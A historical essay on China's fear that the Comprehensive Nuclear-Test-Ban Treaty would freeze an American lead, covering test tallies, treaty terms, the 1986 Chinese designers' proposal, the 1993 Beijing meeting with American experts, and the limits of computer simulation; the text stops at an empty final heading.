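# China's fear that the nuclear test ban would freeze an American lead, and the part played by computer simulation

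## Why states test nuclear weapons, and what the 1996 treaty bans

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, whether military or civilian. Most states have signed it, but it has not entered into force. China signed on 24 September 1996, the day the treaty opened for signature, but has never ratified it.

In the decade before the 1996 treaty, Chinese weapon designers, scholars and diplomats argued that a ban would hurt China far more than the United States. China had exploded about 40 nuclear devices by the early 1990s and the United States more than 1,000, and American laboratories had the computers and instruments to keep working on warheads after the explosions stopped. According to this freeze argument, a ban would make the inequality permanent. The strength of the argument depends on what a state learns from test explosions and which of those things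 it can learn in other ways.

### What a test explosion is for

The United States held the first nuclear test, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, to find out whether its device would work. The plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki three weeks later closely resembled that device. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima had never been tested, so a state can have a crude weapon without testing one, but more ambitious designs are harder to trust untested. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which favours the ban, argues in its *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2017) that even states that already have nuclear weapons cannot field new models in full confidence without testing them. It counts this limit as one of the ban's merits.

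Testing also lets designers make warheads smaller and lighter. A lighter warhead travels farther on the same missile, and several may fit on a missile that once carried one. But a smaller weapon leaves less room for design error, so designers have more reason to check their calculations with a test explosion. Much of China's testing was meant to make its warheads smaller. Zhang (2025), in *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, examines the purpose of each Chinese test and concludes that China can build smaller and lighter warheads than some outsiders have thought. If he is right, China was in a better position when it stopped testing in 1996 than its small number of tests suggests.

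States also test to check the weapons they already have. Warheads age, and their owners want to know that an old one would still work and that an accident would not set it off. American "safety experiments" checked that a device would not produce a nuclear explosion if its chemical explosive went off by mistake. By 1993 US law allowed weapons tests only for safety or reliability. Of the purposes of testing, this is the one a state can most easily meet without explosions. In 2002 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences judged that the United States could keep confidence in its existing warheads under a ban if it spent enough on their upkeep, according to the Arms Control Association's summary, *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*. That judgement does not cover new warheads, which are a harder case.

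Finally, a test produces measurements that can be used in later weapons work. *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), the U.S. Department of Energy's official list, describes "weapons related" tests as a way to gather data on nuclear devices. The department's earlier *Announced United States Nuclear Tests* (1993) defined the same category as trials of a device intended for a particular weapon system, and it placed 654 of the 824 American tests it listed in that category. The two descriptions are compatible, because a test of one warhead also produced readings that could help check calculations for the next.

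### Why a simulation needs past explosions

A weapon code is a computer program that calculates, in very small time steps, how the materials in a warhead move, heat up and react. Physicists know the underlying laws fairly well, but no computer can solve the equations exactly for a whole weapon, so the program divides the weapon into small cells and approximates what happens in each. It also relies on estimates of how materials behave at temperatures and pressures that few laboratories can reach. Its writers adjust the uncertain numbers until the program reproduces the measurements from a real explosion. Then they check its results against an explosion they did not use to make the adjustments.

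If a code's results agree with the records of past tests, its writers have grounds to trust it for similar weapons, but much weaker grounds for a weapon unlike any in the record. Two codes can both reproduce every past test, because their errors happen to cancel out in those cases, and still give different predictions for a new design. Running them again can't show which is right. That takes a new measurement, which under a test ban has to come from an experiment short of a nuclear explosion.

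Computing power adds to test data but does not replace it. According to a review by the US National Academies, the ability to certify a warhead depends on an understanding of the physics, data from past explosions, computation, and data from other past and present experiments. A faster computer lets scientists use finer cells in their simulations and drop cruder approximations, which leaves fewer numbers to adjust. It also makes old test records more useful, since scientists can re-examine a 1970s explosion with a better code and learn something the original team missed. A state with few test records gains less from the same computer.

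The claim that the ban favoured states with more tests is separate from the claim that it favoured states with better computers. Judging by the test record alone, Russia gained from the ban much as the United States did, but it may not have if the advantage came from computers. Even if both claims are true, they do not establish why China has not ratified the treaty, which is a question about motives.

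In China this problem fell to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, formerly called the Ninth Academy, which designs the country's nuclear weapons. Its centre for theory and computing is the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics (IAPCM) in Beijing.

### How many tests each state carried out

The counts below come from *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, which the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, last reviewed in October 2025. The atmospheric counts include the few underwater tests.

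| State | Atmospheric | Underground | Total | First test | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 815 | 1,030 | 1945 | 1992 |
| Soviet Union/Russia | 219 | 496 | 715 | 1949 | 1990 |
| France | 50 | 160 | 210 | 1960 | 1996 |
| China | 23 | 22 | 45 | 1964 | 1996 |
| United Kingdom | 21 | 24 | 45 | 1952 | 1991 |
| North Korea | 0 | 6 | 6 | 2006 | 2017 |
| India | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1974 | 1998 |
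| Pakistan | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1998 | 1998 |
| All | 528 | 1,528 | 2,056 | | |

Sources differ slightly on the number of American tests. The total of 1,030 leaves out 24 tests that the United States held jointly with Britain in Nevada, which the table credits to Britain; including them gives 1,054. The Department of Energy's 2015 list also totals 1,054 but divides it into 1,026 American and 28 joint tests, apparently because it counts four storage and transport experiments as joint. The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, a table that runs to September 1996, gives 1,032 and seems to include the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Both tables give 45 for China.

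Documents from the early 1990s give much lower American figures because the United States had kept some of its tests secret. The Department of Energy's list of May 1993 had 824 American and 23 joint tests, 847 in all, with a notice that information on other underground tests remained classified. On 7 December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary disclosed 204 more. O'Leary (1993) explained in *Openness* that the government had kept quiet so that the Russians could not monitor the tests. The new total was 1,051, later corrected to 1,054.

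Outsiders had already detected some of the 204 missing tests through seismic monitoring and other means. *United States Nuclear Tests* (Norris and Cochran, 1994) puts the number detected at 111, and the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Reveals 204 Nuclear Tests, Plutonium Exposure* (1993) gives an independent estimate of about 118. A Chinese or Western paper from 1992 that credits the United States with 850 or 950 tests therefore reflects the information available to its author. China's own total was lower in 1992 than it is now because China was still testing. By the yearly counts in the tally, it had carried out 38 tests by the end of 1992 and carried out seven more before it stopped in July 1996.

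The gap was very large on any of these counts. The United States carried out 96 tests in 1962 alone, more than twice as many as China in its whole history. It had more data, but the overall ratio of about 23 tests to 1 is only a crude measure of how much more it knew. Not every American test taught designers much about warheads. Plowshare, a programme to find peaceful uses for nuclear explosives, accounted for 27 tests, and others measured what a blast does to military equipment or helped seismologists to detect foreign tests. Britain carried out 45 tests, the same number as China, but it tested alongside the United States under a cooperative agreement of 1958, and China had no such partner.

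### What the treaty forbids and what it leaves alone

States negotiated the CTBT from January 1994 to August 1996 in the Conference on Disarmament, which meets in Geneva and decides by consensus. In Article I, each party agrees not to set off any "nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", to prevent such explosions anywhere under its control, and not to encourage or take part in anyone else's (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026).

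The treaty's preamble, quoted by the Arms Control Association, gives its aims as "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons" and ending work on advanced new types. The drafters wanted to hold weapon design where it was. The argument that the ban would freeze an American lead also assumes that design would stop advancing, and adds that it would stop at very different levels in different states.

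The treaty does not define "nuclear explosion". According to the US government's analysis of Article I, which the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, American negotiators decided at the outset that a definition was unnecessary and would probably cause trouble. The main negotiating powers settled on a shared reading, zero yield, which bans any explosion, however small, that releases energy from a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. In such a reaction, each atom that splits causes, on average, at least one more to split. If it causes fewer than one, the reaction stops and the material is "subcritical".

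That reading leaves much weapons research outside the ban. Computer simulation involves no explosion, and subcritical experiments subject nuclear material to a violent shock without producing a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Arms Control Association's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* reports that the American analysis also lists as permitted nuclear reactors, machines that deliver intense pulses of electrical power, and inertial confinement fusion (ICF), which heats and compresses a tiny capsule of fuel, usually with lasers, until its atoms fuse.

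ICF stands out on that list because the ban covers fusion explosions as well as fission ones, and a capsule that ignites releases a burst of fusion energy. The National Academy of Sciences report *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) records that the negotiators understood ICF to be exempt, though Article I contains no exception for lasers.

Critics in the United States have objected to the treaty's lack of a definition for years. A commentary in The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, argues that without one the treaty cannot be the zero-yield treaty the State Department describes. The objection has some weight, because a state could in principle read the words more loosely than its rivals do. The suspicion persists, and Kimball (2025), who directs the Arms Control Association and supports the ban, wants the five main nuclear powers to hold technical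 talks on very small explosions at former test sites.

For the argument that the ban would freeze an American lead, the list of permitted work matters more than the dispute over tiny yields. The treaty allows China and the United States to do the same work, but Chinese critics doubted that China in the 1990s had the lasers, computers and test data to gain as much from it.

### Signature, ratification and the 44 states

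A state joins a treaty like this one in two steps. By signing, it accepts the text and takes on a limited duty not to undermine the treaty's purpose. By ratifying, usually after a vote in its legislature, it agrees to be fully bound once the treaty is in force. China and the United States have signed the treaty but not ratified it.

The treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states named in its second annex have ratified it, according to *Text of the Treaty*, published by the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* identifies the 44 as the members of the Conference on Disarmament that had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. They include the five recognised nuclear powers as well as India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Any one of the 44 can keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it. Nine of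 the 44 ratifications are now missing, including Russia's, which was given in 2000 and withdrawn in 2023.

The test ban that Chinese scientists feared would freeze an American lead has never come into force. The large nuclear powers have refrained from testing since 1996 mostly because of their own moratoriums, which each government declared for itself and can end. The American moratorium dates from 1992, and in October 2025 President Trump suggested that he would order a return to testing. Even if the treaty were in force, a party could withdraw if extraordinary events put its supreme interests at risk, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs notes in *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

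## 1986 to 1992: Chinese weapon designers warn that a ban is coming

Designers at the Ninth Academy warned China's leaders about a test ban in 1986, eight years before negotiations on the treaty opened in Geneva. They had spent about a decade trying to make warheads smaller. Their ideas had worked in tests, but the designers had not yet tested a finished warhead, and China conducted no tests in 1986.

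### An unfinished generation of warheads

The bomb that China dropped from an aircraft in a 1965 test weighed several tonnes. Yu (2009), an engineer who worked on the country's first generation of nuclear weapons, writes in *我国核武器工程的开创* ("The Founding of China's Nuclear Weapons Engineering") that developing it took about 28 years and a little over 20 tests. Before they had finished the first generation, designers began to explore a second, because they wanted warheads that were smaller, easier to move and better able to get past defences.

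The main difficulty was finding how small the primary of a hydrogen bomb could be. The primary is a fission explosion that sets off a second stage containing fusion fuel. A smaller primary makes the warhead lighter, but below some size it is too weak to set off the second stage. Yu Min, who led the theoretical work, compared the search for that limit to "drawing near a precipice", according to *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"* (Ray 2015), a history of China's neutron bomb that draws on the scientists' biographies. Calculation could narrow the range, but only a test could show that a particular primary was strong enough.

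Even calculating was hard, because the academy's theory institute, now the IAPCM, had moved to a valley in Sichuan in 1969, while its computer, which could not be moved, stayed in Beijing. Within a month or so the scientists started going back to the capital to use it. Wu, Wang and He (2025), three members of the institute, recount in *周光召与中国核武器科技事业* ("Zhou Guangzhao and China's Nuclear Weapons Science and Technology") that the scientists were still working there in October 1984, officially on business trips.

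From 1977 the designers also had orders to develop a neutron bomb, a weapon that kills mainly by radiation and does less damage by blast. Some of them thought China did not need one and feared that it would delay the smaller warheads. The designers combined the two projects because both needed a small primary, and China held five tests for them between October 1982 and December 1984. The last, on 19 December 1984, confirmed the physical principles. Deng Jiaxian, a physicist who had led the academy, wrote a poem about it in which the "second generation of light boats" has passed the bridge.

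The poem was a little premature, because testing a principle shows only that an effect occurs in an experimental device. A warhead also has to fit on a missile, survive the flight and explode with a predictable force. Ray reports that in 1986, after ten years of work on smaller warheads, Yu Min told the academy's new director that the designs still had not become weapons.

### Thirty months without a test

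China did not test again until 5 June 1987. Ray links the pause to changes at the top of the Chinese state. Deng Xiaoping, the country's leader (no relation to Deng Jiaxian), expected 10 to 15 years of peace. He cut the army by a million people and moved resources to civilian industry. The weapons programme also lost its strongest patrons in September 1985, when Marshal Nie Rongzhen and General Zhang Aiping retired from the party's Central Committee.

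Money for nuclear forces was also short. The government did not fund enough work to ensure that China's only intercontinental missile could reliably reach the United States, according to *The Bomb is Back* (Zhao, 2026), a review of three books on China's nuclear forces. In 1985 Deng Xiaoping told the military to "be patient".

The pause overlapped with a Soviet moratorium, but the moratorium cannot have started it, because Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, announced it in July 1985, seven months after China's most recent test. The moratorium may have helped to prolong the pause, since Ray dates the moratorium's end to February 1987 and China tested four months later. The two need not be connected, though, because a programme with little money and no powerful patron could easily go two and a half years between tests.

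The designers were worried because Gorbachev was also challenging President Reagan to sign a treaty banning all tests. The latest term of the Soviet moratorium ran out on 6 August 1986. Twelve days later Gorbachev defended the moratorium on Soviet television in *Заявление Генерального секретаря ЦК КПСС М.С. Горбачева по советскому телевидению* (1986), saying that the Soviet Union had kept to it strictly for a year. If Reagan agreed to a treaty, two countries that had each tested hundreds of times would be asking China to stop after 32.

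An agreement was less likely than the designers feared. A test ban was the first item on the Conference on Disarmament's agenda. The conference's record for 26 June 1986, *第三六五次全体会议最后记录* (1986), lists the American, Chinese and Mongolian delegates as that day's speakers, and the American ambassador spoke about chemical weapons. The United States went on testing for another six years.

### Who wrote the 1986 proposal, and what it argued

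Chinese accounts usually credit Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min with the proposal that China speed up its nuclear testing. According to a profile of Yu from the Shanxi Evening News, *中国氢弹之父于敏* (2023) ("Yu Min, Father of China's Hydrogen Bomb"), they made it to the central leadership in early 1986, after studying where nuclear weapons technology was heading and assessing how far China had come. Deng had learned in July 1985 that he had cancer, and he spent his last year in hospital.

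*邓稼先：如果有来生，我还选择中国* (2023) ("Deng Jiaxian: If There Is Another Life, I Still Choose China") calls the document 中国核武器发展规划建议书, or "Proposal for a Development Plan for China's Nuclear Weapons". This profile of Deng, which first appeared in 2021 in the Communist Party newspaper Study Times, too names Yu as his co-author. Deng died on 29 July 1986. According to the profile, his last words were "Don't let others leave us too far behind."

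Ray adds a third author, Hu Side, a physicist whom Deng Jiaxian called to his bedside along with Yu. The three men addressed their report to the Central Committee but got it to Deng Xiaoping through personal contacts, perhaps because the programme's leaders no longer had much influence in the bureaucracy. Ray also mentions two reports that Yu sent to the academy's director that year, so some of the disagreement over authorship may come from writers describing different documents. A "development plan" also sounds broader than a request for more tests.

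According to Ray, the designers argued that the other nuclear powers might soon have no further need to test. Political pressure for a ban could then grow, so China had to finish a small warhead before a treaty arrived. The argument assumes, though Ray does not say so, that governments are readier to give up something they no longer need. If so, a ban would come when it suited the leading powers, whatever stage China had reached.

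Some accounts attribute a stronger argument to the proposal, that the leading powers' designs were already close to their theoretical limit and those powers would therefore lose almost nothing from a ban. That wording is not in either profile or in Ray's summary. A state can run out of reasons to test long before its designs reach the limits of physics. If American designs were near the limit, a ban would preserve a gap with China that would otherwise have shrunk by itself. In Ray's version, the Americans might still have been able to improve their weapons but seen no need to.

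The exact wording of the 1986 proposal may stay uncertain, since it does not seem to have been published and none of these writers quotes from it. Even the plan for a second generation that Zhou Guangzhao, then head of the theory institute, drew up in the 1970s is still classified, according to Wu and colleagues. Outsiders know about the 1986 proposal from later recollections. The Chinese biographies that Ray uses date from 2000 onwards, at least 14 years after the proposal and several years after China signed the treaty. Their writers knew that a ban had come, so they could easily have remembered the warning as clearer than it was. They were also writing soon after a committee of the US House of Representatives had accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and Ray notes that they all stress self-reliance.

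The Study Times profile says the proposal allowed China to reach "the level of laboratory simulation" before the ban. That describes what China wanted from its tests in the 1990s, and may be hindsight rather than what a dying man wrote in 1986. In Ray's account, the designers wanted test explosions so that they could finish a warhead, and their case did not involve computers.

The designers also stood to gain from the warning. The government had stopped their tests and was cutting military budgets, and a deadline set by foreigners gave them grounds to ask for money. Their fear could still be sincere, because a designer whose best work had never gone beyond an experimental device had good reason to dread a ban. But the proposal is much stronger evidence of what the weapons laboratories believed in 1986 than of what the diplomats or the army thought.

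### The tests of 1987 to 1992

The Central Committee approved the proposal and paid for the work. The test of June 1987 was a large underground explosion, which Ray thinks was probably meant to complete a smaller warhead for the DF-5, China's intercontinental missile. On 29 September 1988 China successfully tested a neutron bomb design. That year Liu Huaqiu, a weapons specialist who had worked on the neutron bomb's testing, published articles arguing that China did not need the bomb because it was expensive and did not fit the country's pledge of no first use. He still wanted China to master the technology and keep it in reserve. According to Zhao's summary of Zhang's book, Deng Xiaoping and other senior officials decided against deploying the bomb.

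The designers valued the 1988 test for more than the bomb itself, because they had much better measuring equipment than before. Yu Min later said that by the end of the 1980s his colleagues had mastered the principles of a new kind of small primary. With so few tests, the designers had to learn as much as possible from each one. Wu and colleagues describe the institute's working rule as doing careful theory first, then running one test that yields many results.

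In 1989 a small group at the academy began planning another new warhead. Ray counts 11 tests between 1990 and 1996, most likely to fit smaller warheads to a new generation of missiles, including the land-based DF-31 and the submarine-launched JL-2. Four of those tests took place by the end of 1992. Citing Zhang's book, Schneider (2026) says in *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability* that a 1992 test involved a warhead for the DF-31. Its primary was "boosted", meaning that a little fusion fuel inside it strengthened the fission explosion, so the primary could be smaller and lighter. Schneider is a former Pentagon official who favours a return to American testing, and he is reporting Zhang's findings second-hand. But the purpose he gives for the test agrees with Ray's account, published ten years before Zhang's book.

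After the Central Committee's approval, China at first tested less often than it had before 1985. It had held 32 tests in the 20 years to the end of 1984, about 1.6 a year, but held only six from 1987 to 1992, or one a year. The rate rose to nearly two a year only from 1993, when a treaty was clearly coming. The proposal's most visible effect was therefore to restart testing. It may also have led to better instruments and preparation, which a count of tests would not show.

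How much credit the proposal deserves is also open to question. Wu and colleagues give much of it to Zhou Guangzhao's plan from the 1970s, and say that by following it the designers made Chinese weapons among the most advanced in the world before the ban. Their article is a tribute to Zhou, and one of its three authors, He Xiantu, worked on the neutron bomb. The two explanations are compatible, since the plan set out what to build and the proposal secured funding for the tests. Hu Side connects the two, as Zhou trained him in the 1960s and he later helped lead China's last ten tests.

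The designers also took an interest in laboratory methods. Yu Min had promoted research on laser fusion since the early 1980s, for its military and energy uses. In 1988 he and two senior colleagues wrote to Deng Xiaoping and other leaders asking them to speed up work on inertial confinement fusion, and the leadership agreed.

### The other nuclear powers stop testing

The ban the designers had expected in 1986 did not come, but within six years the other nuclear powers had stopped testing on their own. On 5 October 1991 Gorbachev announced a new one-year moratorium, which Russia continued after the Soviet Union broke up that December. France suspended its tests in April 1992. That autumn the US Congress passed a nine-month halt, which President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed into law. The law allowed only a limited number of tests afterwards and none after September 1996, unless another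 country tested after that date. Britain tested in Nevada, so it had to stop too.

That left China, which still had not finished its new warheads, as the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers without a moratorium. Other countries had also tested in most earlier years, but now each Chinese test would stand out, and governments that wanted a treaty would direct their complaints at Beijing.

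Schneider draws the opposite conclusion from the same dates. He argues that American weapons froze in 1992, because the United States has not improved their performance since, while China kept testing until 1996 and caught up. The United States did stop first, and China used the extra four years. But by 1992 the United States had conducted more than 1,000 tests and had a full range of modern warheads in service. Judgments of how nearly China caught up depend on Zhang's reconstruction of its designs from open sources.

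The United States began its stockpile stewardship programme only after its nuclear tests had ended, about seven years after Deng Jiaxian and his colleagues wrote their proposal, so the Chinese designers could not have been reacting to the programme. American computers were already much better in 1986, but the designers were worried about unequal test records and unfinished warheads. The claim that American computers would widen the gap under a ban became important later.

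Chinese scholars soon considered what the moratoria meant for China. Shen (1993), in *克林顿政府对中国核试验可能产生的影响* ("The Possible Impact of the Clinton Administration on China's Nuclear Tests"), expected Clinton, unlike Bush, to openly support an end to testing. He wrote that this, together with the many non-nuclear states that wanted an early treaty, could affect China's own tests, and he discussed several ways China might respond. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *The Comprehensive Test Ban* covers a four-day meeting in Beijing in June 1993, where Chinese weapon scientists discussed a test ban with American visitors.

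## 1993: the Chinese case against an early test ban

The other four nuclear powers had stopped testing, and campaigners for a treaty wanted to know whether China would stop too. In March 1993 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that had worked for a test ban since the 1980s, asked the Ninth Academy for a meeting. Its delegation of six met about 25 Chinese experts at the IAPCM in Beijing from 1 to 4 June. The Chinese speakers explained why they thought an early ban would be unfair, and a scholar in Shanghai published his own argument against one the same year.

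### The Beijing meeting

The account of the meeting is unofficial and comes from the American side. Christopher Paine, who worked for the Council, compiled it from his own notes and those of other visitors. These were chiefly Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped design the first American hydrogen bomb, and George Bunn, an arms control specialist at Stanford. An interpreter translated much of the discussion, and some of the visitors never checked the finished text. Hu Side, by then the Ninth Academy's deputy director, asked the Americans to keep the discussion out of the newspapers, which may have made his colleagues franker. But they also knew that Paine would report to officials in Washington, which gave them a reason to press their country's case.

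Chen Xueyin, a senior weapon scientist at the academy, gave the fullest version of that case. Chen pointed out that South Africa and Israel had built small arsenals without tests, so a ban would do little to stop new nuclear states. It would matter most for advanced warheads, and therefore for countries that already had nuclear weapons. Chen said none of those countries should use a ban to limit others and "preserve one's own superiority". Under the START II agreement of January 1993, the United States and Russia could each still deploy 3,000 to 3,500 strategic warheads in 2003, and Chen expected thousands of tactical ones to remain. Their arsenals would outnumber those of Britain, France and China by an order of magnitude, and a ban, in the words of Chen's note, "can only freeze situation".

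Li Bin, an arms control researcher, noted that the United States had carried out about 1,000 tests and China about 40. A 1992 American law allowed up to 15 more tests, mainly for safety, before a cut-off in September 1996. Li objected that the United States was setting everyone's timetable by its own needs, when other countries might have their own reasons to test. He said the side that had tested most should stop first, without conditions. Paine agreed that this would be equitable but thought it "not good politics". He warned that if China went on testing after 1996, the Americans, British, French and Russians would resume testing.

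Hu Side based his paper on China's restraint. China had tested about once a year and the United States about 20 times, and China had never planned to match the American or Russian arsenals. He wanted those two countries to lead in "three stops and one reduction", China's standing demand that they stop testing, improving and making nuclear weapons and cut the ones they had. In September the government also publicly claimed a "very restrained attitude" to testing, according to the Los Angeles Times article *China Says It Is ‘Restrained’ Toward Nuclear Tests*, while American officials were accusing it of preparing a test.

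Liu Gongliang of the IAPCM thought an immediate ban and no progress at all were equally unrealistic. He suggested a transition in which the nuclear powers would accept limits on the number of tests, their size, or both. He said a limit of two tests a year for each power might win wide support. A size limit of one kiloton, the energy of 1,000 tons of chemical explosive, would be hard to verify, so he proposed 10 or 20 kilotons.

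These limits would have been formally equal but would have restricted the United States more than China. A quota of two tests a year would not have slowed China's testing, while the United States had held between 11 and 18 tests in every year of the 1980s. The proposed size limit suited China too. Ray Kidder, a retired physicist from the Livermore weapons laboratory, had told the meeting that one kiloton was enough for reduced-yield tests of a hydrogen bomb's primary. At 10 or 20 kilotons, China could have kept working on small primaries, which its designers most needed to perfect. Liu could fairly have replied that the American timetable, with its 15 tests and its end date, suited the United States just as well.

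Several Chinese speakers said that a promise not to use nuclear weapons first mattered more than a test ban. Thomas Cochran, the Council's senior scientist, asked whether China would stop testing by a fixed date if others did. Du Shuhua, who had presented a paper on verification, said China could consider it if all the nuclear powers pledged no first use. Kidder then asked about September 1996, and Chen said yes, provided they all agreed not to use the weapons. Bunn had already told them that supporters of such a pledge could not get it through the American government.

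Over lunch Chen gave a more practical reason for delay. The academy was working on insensitive high explosives, which are less likely to go off in a fire or a crash, and needed "not very many, only a few" more tests. According to Paine's summary, the weapon scientists were unsure whether they could finish by 1996 but did not want to test indefinitely. China had pledged in 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first, so its demand for such a pledge was sincere in that sense, but the demand would also give the designers time, because Washington was almost certain to refuse it.

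### Could computers replace American tests?

Tan Han, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies who had served at the Conference on Disarmament, had read that the United States and Russia could both simulate tests on computers. Tan asked whether the Americans could now guarantee their weapons without any more explosions.

Paine answered that simulation and the records of past tests would be enough to maintain existing weapons. He said Americans disagreed about how far designers could get with a new weapon using computer models alone. The Los Angeles Times (1993) similarly reported that summer that simulators could reproduce nearly all the main functions of live tests except the development of new warheads. Many of those simulators were machines that exposed military equipment to X-rays or blast, so "simulation" in 1993 did not always mean computing.

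Chen doubted that anyone could stay confident in such complicated weapons for 30 to 50 years. Kidder replied that American warheads were robust, meaning that small variations in materials, manufacture or the strength of the primary made little difference to the result. He had compared predicted and measured yields in the test record, and the predictions were nearly always good. The few exceptions were radical designs that their makers had already thought risky.

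Garwin said the United States could keep a reliable stockpile for decades or even centuries. Inspectors had found the flaws in well-tested American warheads by taking them apart and running non-nuclear tests. He thought the doubt was about cost. With a large stockpile, it might pay to replace a faulty warhead with a more durable design, but with a small one it was cheaper to make the old design again, even if each copy lasted only ten years instead of 30.

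Kidder's advice about small stockpiles should have encouraged the Chinese, who had only a few hundred warheads. But remanufacture works for a design that has already passed its tests, and China's new small warheads had not. Kidder also cautioned that he could speak only for American weapons.

Hu asked how a country that stopped testing would keep people who knew how to design a warhead. Garwin suggested giving newcomers modern computers and asking them to calculate old tests without seeing the results, then comparing their answers with the measurements. Paine noted that the United States had about 1,000 tests of some 90 weapon types to draw on. China could train its designers the same way, but it had only 38 tests to use.

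### Shen Dingli's three options

Shen taught at Fudan University in Shanghai and published in its social science journal. He believed that China had a sovereign right to test, and also a duty to work towards nuclear disarmament under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had joined in 1992. He thought an immediate halt would plainly be unfair, because if the United States still worried about the safety of its warheads after nearly 1,000 tests, China probably had similar problems to solve after 38.

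He then considered three options for China. The first was to continue testing for a long time on grounds of sovereignty. The designers would be well prepared for a ban, but other governments could unite against China, and developing countries might blame it for wrecking both the test ban and the non-proliferation treaty, which was due for renewal in 1995. The second was to declare a moratorium and decide later, but China would lose precious years for safety tests. The third was to plan, publicly or not, to conclude a ban with the other nuclear powers in 1995 and stop all tests by about 1996. China would gain the diplomatic initiative, but its engineers would have to hurry, and the make-up of its nuclear forces might suffer.

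Shen did not formally choose, but he advised making the most of the few years before a ban. China should drop any tactical nuclear weapons still under test and reconsider any plan for land-based missiles with several warheads, since the United States and Russia were giving those up. It should consider using the same warhead on a land-based missile and its submarine-launched counterpart, such as the DF-31 and JL-2, and speed up work on warhead safety. The fifth of his seven suggestions was to shift the emphasis to non-nuclear methods, such as computer simulation of the separate processes in a nuclear explosion and experiments with no nuclear yield.

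China's official position that autumn looked much like the third option. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a Stanford report on the Geneva talks, records that on 5 October 1993 China promised to help conclude a treaty "no later than 1996". China also carried out a test that day, although more than 20 countries had urged it not to. President Clinton told the Department of Energy to prepare to test the following year if necessary, according to the statement in the White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1993). None of this shows that officials followed Shen. Anyone planning for China had to work with the September 1996 date in American law.

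### The argument step by step

Neither Shen nor the speakers in Beijing set out the freeze argument formally. Put together, their case runs roughly as follows.

1. The United States and Russia have tested far more often than China and have far larger arsenals.
2. States need test explosions to develop advanced warheads and to stay sure of the ones they have.
3. A ban would therefore hold each state at the level it had reached when the ban began.
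4. The arms reductions already agreed would leave a wide gap.
5. An agreement that keeps the strongest states ahead is unfair unless they give something up first.

The conclusion is that the United States and Russia should move first, and that China should have time to finish its tests.

**The gap in tests and arsenals.** Robert Norris, another of the visitors, brought tables to Beijing listing 942 known tests and 10,500 active warheads for the United States, and 38 tests and 450 warheads for China. The ratio of tests exaggerates China's handicap, because a state tests designs and can make any number of copies of a design that works. Norris suggested that China had tested little because it had few types of warhead, and Hu said he believed this was right. The United States had researched about 100 designs, an average of nine or ten known tests for each. If China had four basic types, its 38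 tests would give about the same average.

Norris also thought that China could have tested many more times if it had wanted to, so part of the gap was China's own choice. Hu's appeal to restraint is a good answer to this, because a ban that freezes every state's position favours the states that raced over the one that held back. It would also be odd to tell China that it should have tested more.

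Kidder and Garwin had a strong case about existing warheads, and later American experience has mostly supported it, but they did not claim that a state could develop a new warhead without tests. Norris estimated that a new American design took about 20 tests in the early years and five or six by 1993. The United States had the best computers and still needed several tests for each new design, so a ban would restrain American designers too.

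American officials had helped the Chinese case, though. Richard Claytor, who ran the Department of Energy's weapons programmes, told a Senate committee in August 1992 that any nation with nuclear weapons feels it must test them to be sure of their safety and reliability. Other department officials said they needed 25 tests to make safety improvements, although according to Shen, Kidder thought four would be enough. Shen's inference that China must have safety problems too was reasonable for anyone who believed Claytor, but less so for anyone who believed Kidder.

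Chen's remark about freezing referred to the number of warheads, which a test ban does not limit. Under a ban, China could still build as many copies of a tested warhead as it could afford. Sha Zukang, China's chief negotiator for the treaty from 1995, told Heilmann (2016), in *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang*, that a test ban curbs improvements in quality, while a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons would curb quantity. Chen may have meant only that a test ban would not shrink the big arsenals. That is true, but it is an argument for disarmament, and it is a reason to delay a test ban only if delay would bring disarmament closer.

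A test ban holds back warhead designs, and one in 1993 would have come before China had finished its small warheads. By its last test, China had had three more years to work on them. The fear of a freeze was therefore much better founded for a ban in 1993 than for the one that states actually signed.

Chen was right that the gap would stay wide after the planned reductions. *Clinton Should Avoid New Nuclear Tests*, an American opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor that autumn, put the American arsenal at 9,000 warheads and the Chinese at 250 to 350, and projected 3,500 American warheads after START II. At the higher Chinese figure, the ratio would fall from about 26 to one to ten to one. Chen also objected that the START agreements left stored warheads untouched, and Garwin agreed that the two sides ought to destroy their surplus. But the ratio would still fall by more than half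 in a decade, so the American lead in warheads was not frozen, and the reductions did not depend on whether anyone tested.

Paine had already conceded to Li Bin that, in fairness, the Americans should go first. His better reply was that China would also gain from a ban, because it could keep India, which had tested once, in 1974, from developing thermonuclear weapons. This is the freeze argument with China in the stronger position. India could complain of China's 38 tests much as China complained of America's 942, and a principle that excused China from stopping would also excuse India from accepting a ban. Chen did not think a ban would stop a determined state, because the desire for nuclear weapons matters more than the technology. If Chen was right, a ban would have helped China less, but India's complaint would have been hardly any weaker.

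The premises support delaying a test ban by a few years better than they support refusing one. Liu and Shen both asked for roughly such a delay, and China got it.

### How much of the case rested on simulation

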